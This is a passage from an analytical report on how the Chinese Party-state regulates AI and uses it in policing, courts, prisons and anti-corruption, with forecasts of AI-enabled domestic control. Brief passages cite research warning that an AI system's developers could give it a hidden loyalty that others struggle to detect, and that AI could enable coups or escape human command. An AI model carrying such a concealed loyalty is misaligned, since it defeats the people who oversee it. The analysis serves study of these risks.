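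Xi repeated the point when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi asked for joint work on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed any global rules that might constrain the technology. The next day, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

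The Party has a selfish reason to mean these statements, although Beijing also gives up little by making them and looks responsible while Washington rejects global rules. An AI that obeyed nobody would threaten the Party's rule at least as much as a foreign rumour campaign, and an organisation so preoccupied with command is unlikely to welcome a system that ignores orders. The 2026 framework and the promised duty to disclose incidents are modest evidence that officials are acting on this concern.

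The two fears can also lead to conflicting policies. If the main danger is AI in the hands of hostile forces, China needs to catch up with them fast, and Chen's call for better chips and software makes sense. But catching up fast could increase the danger of AI that nobody controls. Chen doesn't discuss this conflict, and Xi, in his image of the horse, assumes that speed and steadiness go together.

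### Slowed down, or made to fit?

The political rules delayed Chinese chatbots a little. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August, once the new rules were in force. The regulator can also have foreign AI services blocked if they break the rules, so most Chinese people can't lawfully use the best American models. Every developer has to pay for question banks, filters and staff who try to spot euphemisms. These costs are probably a greater burden for a start-up with thirty employees than for Alibaba.

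The industry has grown despite the political rules. Apart from the 500 million users, Chinese open models took 17.1 percent of global downloads over a year, ahead of America's 15.8 percent, according to a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网. Nobody knows how well Chinese companies would have done without the rules, but American limits on chip exports have very likely held them back more, because a chip shortage affects everything a model does, not just the few answers that touch on subjects such as Tiananmen.

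Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance profit from the rules by selling AI censorship tools to smaller firms, which makes compliance cheaper. Police contracts similarly helped facial recognition companies, but no study has measured whether selling censorship tools makes a company more inventive.

Overall, the Party made AI meet its political requirements and slowed its development only slightly. It made almost no concessions on political content in 2023 and has visibly made none since, but within three months it relaxed other draft rules that threatened to cripple the industry. This supports the claim that political security comes first, but it was a fairly easy test because the leadership could get most of what it wanted in both political control and AI development. A very capable model that its developers couldn't make politically reliable would be a harder test.

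Even then, the Party might not have to choose, since a model like that would be unfit for the public but could still be useful to a laboratory or a ministry. The 2023 rules restrict what a chatbot may tell citizens about the police, but they apply only to services for the public, so they don't limit how the police use their own language models.

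## Artificial intelligence in policing and local government

Chinese officials use the term "intelligentization" (智能化) for building AI into security and police work. Their interest in it began well before chatbots. According to *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck 2017), Meng Jianzhu, the security chief who retired in 2017, briefed members of the Politburo Standing Committee in his last address on predicting threats to social order with AI.

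AI is attractive for policing because China has relatively few police. According to Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, China had about one uniformed officer for every 700 people a decade ago, whereas East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166. (Neither figure includes informers. Counting them and part-time spies gives East Germany one agent for every 6.5 people.) China's agencies also worked together poorly. ChinaFile analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to 2020 and concluded in *State of Surveillance* (2020) that coordination between the country's millions of cameras and other devices was "partial at best".

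Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a report for the American research institute RAND, argue that Xi has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. They call intelligentization, the push to use AI in this work, "a workaround, not a restructuring". If a county's police, petition office and grid workers all kept records on the same aggrieved tenant, a restructuring would merge the offices or put one of them in charge. A workaround would leave each office's staff, budget and habits in place and copy the records to a platform that higher officials can see. This provokes less opposition, but someone from one of the offices still has to go and see the tenant. Rinaldi and Mei warn that the push for AI may create new vulnerabilities even as it is meant to remove old ones. For instance, an error in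 the tenant's file does more harm once every office relies on it.

### From the camera to the visit

A handbook published by Tsinghua University in 2018 describes how police should build such platforms and includes screenshots of an application that police in Hunan province used. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), from a newsletter by journalists who used to work in China, goes through them.

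Collecting the data is the easy part. Street cameras film faces, hotels log their guests in real time, and phone companies record who calls whom. People have to use their national identity cards to buy anything from a SIM card to a stand-up comedy ticket, as The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* notes, so many of these records include a name. Grid workers send in reports on their neighbourhoods through a phone app, and petition offices register complaints.

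The platform then has to match records that belong to the same person. In the handbook's design, it computes a single code for each person from several identifiers, so it can match records even for someone without a national identity number. Police bureaus first had to agree on common formats, a slow process that NetAskari considers unfinished.

A police system in Hunan let officers look up a person's hotel stays, journeys, phone contacts and bank records. It also warned them when a "high-risk" individual arrived in their area. An overview screen counted members of ethnic minorities in the district alongside former convicts and drug addicts. Officers apparently needed only a login and internal permission to use the system, not a court order.

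The final step is a visit in person. In late 2022, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against pandemic lockdowns. Ryan and colleagues recount that police traced even some protesters who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and went to their homes to warn them against protesting again. Journalists from NetAskari sometimes found undercover police waiting for them at a station or airport. In both cases, the police were looking for people who had already done something or whom they had a reason to watch. Picking out a future protester whom nobody suspects is much harder.

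Much of this is database work that doesn't need modern AI. Facial recognition helps at the start, and language models can help with the middle step, in which officers used to read the reports and decide which ones to follow up with a visit. In 2025 many police bureaus announced that they had installed models from DeepSeek to assess risks, dispatch officers or analyse data. In December of that year, Ryan and colleagues judged that such uses of generative AI were still at a fairly early stage.

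The same equipment also does a lot of routine city management. Since 2018 Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has had a "City Brain" that tracks 150 indicators, including emergency calls and waste disposal violations. By 2019 it shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police. In 2023 Zhangjiang, a town in the district, ordered a platform to spot illegal parking and street vendors. The platform also had to monitor crowds in real time and set off alarms, which could be sent to the City Brain. The town didn't specify which crowds, so the requirement might cover both a dangerous crush and a protest over unpaid wages. The platform is therefore poor evidence that Pudong's leaders put political security first, though it would help them do so.

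### Systems in use and systems on paper

Officials want to look modern and companies want to sell things, so both have reasons to exaggerate what their AI can do, as Ryan and colleagues warn. The most alarming systems are mostly in patent applications, many of which appear in China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). The examples below run roughly from the best established to the least:

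| System | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Searches of hotel, travel and phone records | Hunan | Screenshots in a 2018 handbook |
| Camera match that led to a fugitive's arrest within 17 minutes | Hangzhou | Police ministry's newspaper, 2020 |
| Crowd alarms | Zhangjiang, Shanghai | Procurement document, 2023 |
| Language model that helps analyse suspects' movements | Weiyuan county, Gansu | Police announcement, 2025 |
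| Early warning of "potential mass incidents" | Fujian Police Academy | Patent, 2025 |
| Risk ratings for petitioners | A law university in Chongqing | Patent |
| AI "City Brain" for the whole city | Hong Kong | Government plan, 2026 |

The Fujian system would use cameras, sound sensors and official reports to detect a crowd as it forms. If it missed one, it would reanalyze the recordings to improve future detection. The Chongqing system is for rooms where petitioners meet officials. It would detect raised voices, scan faces for strong emotion and alert the police. It would also rate people as high risk for reasons such as being homeless, having had no steady job for over a year, or posting inflammatory comments more than three times in a month. Many petitioners have spent years on unresolved complaints, so plenty of them will be angry and out of work whether or not they are dangerous.

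Researchers at Guizhou Normal University suggested using OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents" from reports on people's personality traits and their "exposure to negative cultural influences". They didn't explain how to measure such exposure. A patent doesn't require a working product, so the patents are better evidence of what inventors think the police want than of what the police will use. China Media Project leaves open whether officials will ever fully deploy these systems.

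Companies have promised prediction for years. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, told senior security officials in 2015 that whoever had enough data and computing power could "predict the future", according to The Diplomat (2023). But *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) reports on research into a Chinese company that struggled to develop predictive surveillance under American restrictions. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, 2026) describes documents that set out a similar ambition to link people's movements to their online activity and anticipate what "harmful" individuals would do next, and with whom. The documents don't show that anyone achieved this.

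Purchases are better evidence than patents or brochures because they show that an agency spent money. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) used government and company records to trace surveillance projects in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and found the same basic architecture in all four. The study drew on more than 300,000 procurement records. According to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), the researchers found these records by searching for terms common inside the security system, such as "Eliminate Unseen Threats". A purchase order doesn't prove that the equipment works, but such wording makes it less likely that the buyers were concerned only with ordinary crime.

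### Courts and prisons

In 2017 the Party's central political-legal commission assigned Shanghai to develop a computer system for criminal cases, known as the 206 System. Since 2019 it has combined data from the police, prosecutors and courts. It checks the evidence for gaps, estimates how dangerous a suspect is, and advises on arrests and suspended sentences. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. According to Ryan and colleagues, prosecutors told defendants what the system had recommended but withheld its data, its model and its accuracy. Without that information, a defence lawyer can do little to challenge the recommendation.

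Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models. Prosecutors have to give reasons and complete an approval form if they want to ask for probation when the model recommends prison, or to drop a case when the model recommends pursuing it. In both examples, the prosecutor is more lenient than the model. If being harsher requires no form, busy prosecutors will probably become harsher than before, even though a human still makes every decision. China's top court likewise insists that AI will only assist judges.

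There are ordinary reasons for using AI this way. Chinese courts have long backlogs and too few trained lawyers, and officials in Anhui province say their system cuts the time prosecutors spend reviewing a case by 50 to 70 percent. The system handles theft, injury, traffic accidents and dangerous driving, which have little to do with political security. Brazil's courts are also overloaded and reportedly have more than 140 AI programs. Errors are harder to correct in China, though, because the defence is so weak; Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

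State media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023. At one in Guangzhou, a facial recognition system used for roll calls flagged prisoners who looked angry, and a psychologist then stepped in. The prison authority in Fujian says it is using DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates from their communications, family backgrounds and risk reports. Prisons are among the easiest places to use such technology, because staff already know each inmate's identity and location, and inmates can't easily avoid being monitored.

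### The Fengqiao experience

In 1963 Mao praised Fengqiao, a town in Zhejiang province, for dealing with its "class enemies" locally instead of handing them over to the authorities. The town used public humiliation as well as persuasion. Xi's version of the "Fengqiao experience" is mainly about settling disputes, and the government now wants AI to help. In August 2025 the State Council called for a security system in which people and AI work together, with early warning of trouble. China Media Project suspects that AI may mostly entrench six-decade-old ideas.

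An alert can lead to real help. Suppose a builder complains online that his employer hasn't paid him, and an alert brings a local mediator to the site the next morning. The mediator makes the employer pay, but also advises the builder to delete his post and stay away from workers at other sites who have the same problem. The builder may be satisfied and the local government has avoided a protest, but the other workers may never learn that complaining works.

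The same data can be used to help people or to control them. In the Chongqing patent, one sign of high risk is a report that a petitioner has not left home for seven days or more. A grid worker who received the same report about an 85-year-old widow would visit to check that she was all right. How a visitor treats the person depends on the visitor's instructions and on what superiors reward. An agent who would lose points if a complaint grew into collective action can avoid the penalty by solving the problem or by frightening the person who raised it, which is often easier.

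Official accounts emphasize the benefits of AI. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025 and names AI as a main driver of the country's growing safety. That could be partly true, but a national figure for one year can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes.

### False alarms and false data

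Any system that predicts trouble needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this gives autocrats a dilemma they can't escape. If the threshold is low, the police bother many harmless people and anger some of them, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Because real opponents are rare, most of the people flagged by a broad search will be harmless. Officers can check each alarm by hand, but this creates a backlog, and the system loses the speed that made it attractive. People also adapt, for instance by using new slang or moving to private chats, which makes what the model learned earlier less useful.

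The harm done by a false alarm depends largely on what the police do next. According to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of a police platform in Xinjiang wrongly classified some people as "high risk", and officers had orders to follow the platform without question. An error there could deprive someone of their freedom. In most of China it might mean ten minutes with a grid worker, and a government can make many mistakes of that kind before people protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the perfect police state "mathematically out of reach", but the Party has never needed a perfect one. They are right that better AI can't abolish the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats, but it can reduce both, and a language model that reads each file before anyone makes a visit would relieve much of the bottleneck.

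Dishonest officials may be a bigger problem than statistical error. During the pandemic, a health code on people's phones turned red if they had to quarantine. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province couldn't withdraw their savings. When they set out to protest, many of their codes turned red, although they had no link to any infection. Local officials had used the health code system to block the protest. After a national outcry, the authorities punished five officials, including one from a city political-legal commission. Beijing apparently considered the officials' actions an abuse, or at least an embarrassment. The bank customers had been a local government's problem, but the misuse of the codes made people across the country trust the codes less.

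Officials can also tamper with what goes into the system. As Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, local officials have a reason to suppress alerts when superiors demand stability and to inflate them when superiors demand vigilance. A platform that shows Beijing what is happening in every county also gives county officials a stronger motive to hide things. The companies that sell the software may overstate its reliability too. Some errors are unintentional. NetAskari notes that many regional officers lacked the training to enter data properly, though automatic collection has reduced this problem.

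More data can also help expose lies. A county leader can falsely report that a wage dispute is over, but altering the workers' phone records and bank balances to match is harder. If AI can compare such sources with little effort, local officials will find it harder to deceive their superiors, so they too have good reason to worry about AI.

### "Zero Trust"

From 2012 the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's discipline inspectors tested "Zero Trust", an AI system that looked for corruption among officials. It could search more than 150 protected government databases, map an official's family and friends, and look for signs such as a sudden rise in savings, a new car or a relative's bid for a public contract. It alerted the authorities if it calculated that the chance of corruption was above a set level. According to Chen's South China Morning Post report, *Is China's corruption-busting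 AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, it had caught 8,721 officials by 2019. Most of them kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country, mostly in poor and remote areas. One researcher said the aim was to avoid widespread resistance from bureaucrats, especially the most powerful ones. The system met resistance anyway, and Mayang and Li counties and the city of Huaihua, all in Hunan, switched it off. A discipline official in nearby Ningxiang said that his agency was one of the few still using it and was under "enormous pressure". In Xiushui, a county in Jiangxi province, no officials wanted to supply the data, but they usually gave in after some pressure. Some may have invented data, which the system could detect by comparing sources. It could also check satellite images to see whether a village had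 built the road it had received money for.

According to Chen's article, Zero Trust was bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions, so people had to verify its results. Some officials also questioned its right to search sensitive databases, because no law or regulation authorised a machine to do so. Their objection was reasonable, but police in Hunan could look up an ordinary person's phone contacts and bank records without a court order, and those people had no way to switch the system off.

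Xi told the Party Congress in 2017 that corruption was the greatest threat the Party faced. If he was right, Zero Trust was protecting political security. Local governments abandoned it because it made them uncomfortable. The leadership may not have known, or may have decided that a small experiment wasn't worth a quarrel with officials it needs for everything else. Either way, this is a fairly clear example of local officials setting aside a stated Party priority they were supposed to carry out. The evidence comes mainly from a handful of researchers and officials, many of them anonymous, and the local governments didn't comment.

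The resistance didn't last everywhere. Zhejiang province launched a system to monitor local officials in 2021 and extended it the next year under the guidance of the Party's central discipline commission. By August 2025 it drew on 153 other systems and ran more than 2,900 models, most of which seem to apply fixed rules. It had issued 198,000 red warnings, according to a commentary on 凤凰网, and inspectors had confirmed 73 percent of them. Only 59,000 warnings became leads for investigators, so many of the confirmed ones must have concerned small irregularities. The share that became leads was much lower in Jingmen, a city in Hubei province, where 43 models flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries and produced 85 leads, according to an article translated by Cowhig.

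These systems find irregularities that people would miss. In Zhejiang, AI flagged an oddly high score in an old tender for public lighting, and the investigation led to a prison sentence of two and a half years for Feng Jiang, who had managed projects for a state asset agency. A local inspector said there were too many tenders for his staff to examine every project, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. In Ningbo, another model identified a village official who was collecting unemployment benefit while drawing a public subsidy for his job, although each payment had looked correct to the department that made it.

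The leadership remains cautious about AI. In January 2026 the central discipline commission called for "law-based and regulated" use of technology, according to China Daily (2026), and in June it promised to proceed prudently (稳慎) with large language models. The commentary on 凤凰网 defends this caution, arguing that only a person can take legal responsibility for punishing someone. According to the same commentary, local authorities have built their own systems, and there is no single national platform for handling cases.

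The officials caught in these examples are junior, such as a village cadre, a section head and the deputy director of a nursing home. Petty corruption leaves simple traces in payment records, which may be enough to explain why. But as Cowhig points out, how such systems work in practice depends on who controls the data and decides what counts as abnormal. A provincial leader who can have every village's accounts checked may also be able to keep his own family's accounts out of the database.

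## Forecasts of how the Party would use a decisive AI capability at home

Every system that Chinese police and inspectors use today depends on people, who may be lazy, dishonest or afraid of their superiors. A decisive AI capability would end much of that dependence. In the scenario considered here, the leadership has AI that can read every message sent in China, plan police operations, write most of the news and direct enough drones and robots to break up any crowd, and nobody else in the country has anything close. Several scholars and one AI executive have made forecasts that apply to this scenario, and they disagree mainly about what rulers do once they have little left to fear.

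### How far off it is

No government is known to have a decisive AI capability. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that someone will very likely build what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within several years. He also thinks China is several years behind America in mass-producing advanced chips.

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips, though estimates of the model gap vary. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

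*How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers can't see beforehand. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the private results are probably more reliable. Either gap could grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers) may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. All these figures leave out the stronger models that American companies haven't released.

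To control people at home with AI, the Party only needs to be far ahead of its own citizens, who have no datacentres, rather than ahead of other countries. Amodei imagines several countries with equally powerful AI, where none could conquer the others but each could still repress its own people. The gap with America would still matter, because a foreign agency with better AI might be able to break into the Party's systems. Leaders who suspected this could hardly rely on those systems to replace their police.

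### Stopping opposition before it organises

Organising a protest takes time, because people have to find others with the same grievance, work out whom to trust and agree on a place and a date. Each step leaves traces, and Chinese police already collect many of them but can't read them all. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI's main contribution to surveillance as a dramatic fall in the cost and labour it requires. Amodei thinks that powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so, and find disloyal groups while they are still forming.

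Responding to protests could also take little effort. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber 2025) describes a city-management system that the Chinese company Lenovo introduced in March 2025. Its software agents can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, though people still set the goals and approve the important decisions. The cities of Wuyishan and Yichang were to use it first. Weber imagines an officer telling a later version to make sure a protest doesn't happen again. The system identifies everyone who took part, keeps them off public transport for two days and warns their friends to avoid them. It also makes each participant spend an hour a day with a chatbot that mixes interrogation with political lessons. Few outsiders would hear about this, because nobody goes to prison.

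Officials can know what people are doing without knowing whether it is dangerous. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres overnight to the old city of Kaifeng to eat dumplings. According to Weber, the authorities watched for weeks with drones and cameras and were still shocked. The students were smiling and carrying national flags, so there was no plot to find. Better AI might have predicted how many would come, but it could not have determined how much officials should worry about a large, cheerful crowd.

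### Shaping what people read and believe

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that authoritarian governments censor selectively. They can tolerate a good deal of criticism, and most fear information that helps people to coordinate. A tenant who despises the mayor is no threat until she learns that 500 neighbours agree with her and that they know about each other. An AI assistant could keep her from learning this without lying, by helping her to write her own complaint and never mentioning theirs. The omission would be hard to prove because every user would have a different conversation.

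Amodei fears something stronger, that an AI assistant with years of information about its users could instil almost any ideology in many of them, perhaps most. His evidence is that some users already fall in love with chatbots or develop delusions while talking to them. Those are strong effects on some people, but a government would need to produce a particular political effect in hundreds of millions. Keeping critics apart looks much easier, and a leadership that wanted only to stay in power could stop there. If it also tried to change what people privately believed, that would suggest it wanted conformity for its own sake.

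### Replacing or watching the enforcers

In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in the capital. The leadership imprisoned him and found other commanders. If most of them had also refused, the Party might have lost power.

Rulers still run the risk that their enforcers will refuse orders. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that Iran's AI cameras failed to keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026. The government survived because enough men, including foreign militias, were willing to fire on the crowds. Amodei argues that the need for human enforcers limits how cruel an autocracy can be, since many people will refuse the worst orders. The summary of *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could seize power, likewise points out that even dictators now rely on others.

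AI could remove this limit by doing the enforcers' work. It could also weaken the limit with much less advanced machinery, by watching enforcers too closely for them to agree among themselves to disobey. Police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot in March 2025 as part of a fleet that includes drones and driverless cars. Chinese police robots are allowed to report suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone, though Weber expects that to change.

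He also discusses Minxin Pei's objection that China's system depends on millions of informers and works best when someone visits in person. Pei adds that the Party keeps several rival security agencies so that it never has to trust just one. A single AI that ran everything would remove that protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a system's developers could give it a secret loyalty that others would struggle to detect. A ruler might therefore come to depend on a few hundred engineers instead of two million police officers.

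The same report warns of AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Such a system would make Xi safer and the rest of the Politburo less safe, because they could no longer hope that the guards would hesitate to arrest them. The other members would have good reason to resist it even if they wanted the Party to stay in power as much as Xi did.

### Buying consent

Amodei thinks powerful AI might make economies grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. At 15 percent, an economy doubles in about five years. A government with that much new income could raise pensions, shorten hospital queues and pay workers whose employers had cheated them. It could also deal with complaints before people became angry. Hangzhou already has "digitized civil servants", chatbots that answer questions about paperwork.

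*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that if AI delivers its promised gains, authoritarian governments will have more redundant and disaffected citizens. The government would then have to support people whose work nobody needed. Paying every citizen would suggest that it cared about welfare, but if it stopped paying people after they complained, it would be using the payments to control them.

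### Monopolising advanced AI

The leadership could confine the strongest models to a few agencies, and China's security laws already give it most of the powers it would need to do so. Current policy is almost the opposite. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts thought the 2.8-trillion-parameter model could narrow the gap with America within weeks. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns near the top.

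This openness may not last once the models become more dangerous to governments. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 per release, which a group of dissidents could afford. So far Beijing has presumably judged that the benefits of open models, such as users abroad, are worth the risk.

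For each use, the table lists the aim it would serve and an observation that would weaken the forecast.

| Use | Aim it would serve | What would count against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping opposition early | Political security | Police can identify organisers cheaply but leave peaceful ones alone |
| Shaping belief | Keeping critics apart, or ideological conformity | Chatbots answer political questions frankly, at least in private |
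| Replacing or watching enforcers | Leaders' independence from the police and army | Robots can make arrests, but the law still requires officers who may refuse |
| Buying consent | Popular support, or people's security | Output soars while pensions and wages stagnate |
| Monopolising AI | Control over rivals, including those in the Party | Companies go on publishing models that could help an opposition |

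### The forecast of tighter control

In highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), long before modern AI, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that the worst totalitarian regimes had been short-lived and wondered whether this was inherent or just luck. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China returned to relatively normal life after Mao. In both cases control relaxed because a ruler died, not because he felt safe. Caplan therefore thought the greatest technological danger was anything that solved the problem of succession.

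Caplan also argued that future leaders who learn about freer countries may lose faith in the system, but that a state that isolates them falls behind its rivals. AI that did first-rate research at home would reduce that disadvantage. AI that kept enforcing a dead leader's wishes might solve the succession problem, though Caplan did not describe this possibility. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats his argument as a reason to work on the problem now.

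Davidson and his colleagues explain how a few people could gain enough power to do this, but not what they would do with it afterwards. Amodei says that the Party has the "clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarianism, which may even be the default outcome in China, because the country combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a surveillance state. He runs an American competitor of the Chinese labs and wants Washington to block chip sales to them, so he has a commercial interest in this view. His point about enforcers doesn't depend on that interest. But he infers the Party's motives from how it acted while it still had something to fear.

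Errors and costs currently limit what the police can do. The examples below use invented numbers to show how better AI would affect both.

### Illustration 1: false alarms

If one in 100,000 of China's 1.4 billion people were organising dissent, there would be 14,000 organisers. An AI system that found 90 percent of them would identify 12,600, but it would also wrongly flag some people who were not organisers.

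| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an organiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | about 14 million | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.01 percent | about 140,000 | about 1 in 12 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the same proportion of dissidents in one of their examples, with a system that is 99 percent accurate, and conclude that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That is true of the arithmetic, but the error rate is an assumption. A second check that also wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent people would reduce the false alarms from 14 million to 140,000 if the two checks made unrelated mistakes, but often they wouldn't. If the first check mistook an angry football fan for an agitator because of his language, a second one that read the same messages might well do the same.

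Even 14 million false alarms might not overwhelm the police. China had about two million uniformed officers a decade ago, according to Weber. That would mean seven cases each, which they could finish in a day if each check took an hour. The search would become a serious burden if each check meant an interrogation that a family would remember for years, or if the police had to repeat the search every week.

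### Illustration 2: cheaper intervention

Suppose that intervening against one suspect costs the authorities 100,000 yuan, including officers' time and the anger it causes, and that missing an organiser costs them 20 million. Intervening is then worthwhile for them if the chance that the suspect is an organiser exceeds 100,000 divided by 20 million, which is 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200. If AI reduces the cost of intervening to 10,000 yuan, the threshold falls in proportion, to 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000.

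With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, each person flagged in the first illustration had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being an organiser. At the old cost, the police would leave them alone, because dealing with all 14 million would cost 1,400 billion yuan, nearly as much as China's whole public security budget. At the new cost, dealing with them all would cost 140 billion yuan and stop organisers who would have cost the authorities 252 billion. The authorities would therefore save money by acting against all 14 million, even though almost all of them are innocent.

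As the burden on the state of intervening approaches zero, so does the amount of suspicion needed to justify intervention. The Party's preventive doctrine contains no principle that would stop this process earlier. More accurate AI could slow the process by clearing most innocent people. In the first illustration, the better system spares nearly all of the 14 million. Public anger could also slow it, because anger is part of the burden of intervening and AI may reduce it much less than it reduces spending on police wages.

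### Would a secure ruler relax?

The calculation in the second illustration depends on both the cost of stopping an organiser and the damage a missed one can do. If a decisive AI capability made overthrow nearly impossible, that damage might fall from 20 million yuan to 200,000. Intervention at 10,000 yuan would then be worthwhile only above a suspicion of 5 percent, ten times the original threshold. The reasoning behind the forecast of tighter control therefore supports a forecast of looser control if AI reduces the danger by a larger proportion than it reduces the cost of policing.

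In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), the economist Ronald Wintrobe distinguished between dictators by their aims. A tinpot wants to stay in office and enjoy it, so he represses only as much as he must, and less as he becomes more popular. A totalitarian wants power over people for its own sake, so he uses any added popularity to control them more. In the terms of Xi's doctrine, a tinpot would seek only enough political security to stay in office, while a totalitarian would seek as much as he could get.

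In his chapter *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century but needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. The rest was mainly meant to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants. Rulers with that goal wouldn't become less repressive once they were secure. China today is far less violent than it was under Mao, and the Party mostly lets people choose their jobs, spouses and hobbies, so Caplan's worst cases are a poor guide to its present aims, though they are better evidence of what a party with the same name and structure once wanted.

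Hong Kong's authorities kept tightening control after the organised opposition had gone, though they may still not have felt safe. A decisive AI capability might also leave the Party's leaders feeling unsafe. They would have reason to relax control only if they believed that an organiser they missed could now do less damage, and they would have to keep their system of control running to be sure. They would also worry about someone taking the AI from them, so if they did relax control, they may be most likely to do so unevenly, giving ordinary people more freedom while keeping generals, engineers and Politburo members under constant watch.

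### Would it provide for people?

Beijing's defenders and many of its critics say the Party's legitimacy rests on living standards. Weber, writing about machines only somewhat better than today's, agrees that if the Party failed to deliver prosperity, its robots, drones and cameras would not contain the unrest. His argument does not extend to a decisive capability, which by definition could contain unrest.

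That weakens the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises's argument that the threat of revolution forces dictators to adopt the policies a democracy would have chosen. Caplan (2008), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, disputes this argument. An obvious difficulty is that someone who joins a revolt risks his life and barely changes its chances, so people will put up with a lot before they rebel. The threat would not constrain a ruler whom nobody could overthrow, however much it constrains rulers now.

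Mancur Olson, another economist, argued that dictators have a reason to provide for their people that doesn't depend on fear. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares a secure ruler to a bandit who settles down. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, but one who expects to tax the same villages for decades does better if they prosper, so he builds roads and keeps order. By this argument, a more secure Party would invest more in its people. But the argument holds only while the ruler's income comes from their work. If AI and robots produced most of that income, the ruler would gain little from educating people, much as the rulers of some oil states have little use for their citizens' labour.

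The remaining reason to support people is that the leaders might want to, either out of conviction, since the doctrine calls people's security the ultimate goal, or to be admired. In a very rich economy, modest goodwill would be enough, because a decent pension for everyone might take a tiny share of output. Xu found that Chinese counties with better surveillance spent less on welfare than expected, which is evidence against such generosity, but those counties were short of money. AI might make generous welfare as cheap as surveillance. A government could then keep everyone well fed while watching them closely, so rising incomes would not refute the forecast of tighter control.

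### Chinese scholars

Scholars in China can't easily publish a forecast of how the Party would use AI against its opponents. Their published views are mostly about growth, administration or law, so readers have to infer their views on that question.

Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2018 that AI under market control would lead to mass unemployment and an oligopoly of data billionaires. He argued that a socialist state could use AI to allocate resources and share the wealth, which might finally make a planned economy work. This is the most ambitious version of the forecast that the Party would use AI to provide for people. It would require very strong state control of AI, and the planners would hold all the information the secret police would need.

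Weber recounts that Wu Zhiqiang of the Chinese Academy of Engineering describes a city as a main brain with auxiliary brains that learn together how its communities work. Wu uses the language of urban planning, but the design would suit stability maintenance equally well. The Red Net scholars propose regulating ideology as a high-risk area, which implies that political control should increase as AI grows.

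Zhang Chao and Wu Baiyi's warning about an "oversecuritization trap" gives some support from within China to the forecast that the Party would relax control. If officials can treat too many things as security matters, a confident government might reasonably treat fewer that way. Police officers have other reasons to be cautious about AI. Weber quotes their maxim, "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and reports that they think people are still better at handling emotions and complicated crises. They may be right, but they are also defending their jobs.

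### The dictator's dilemma

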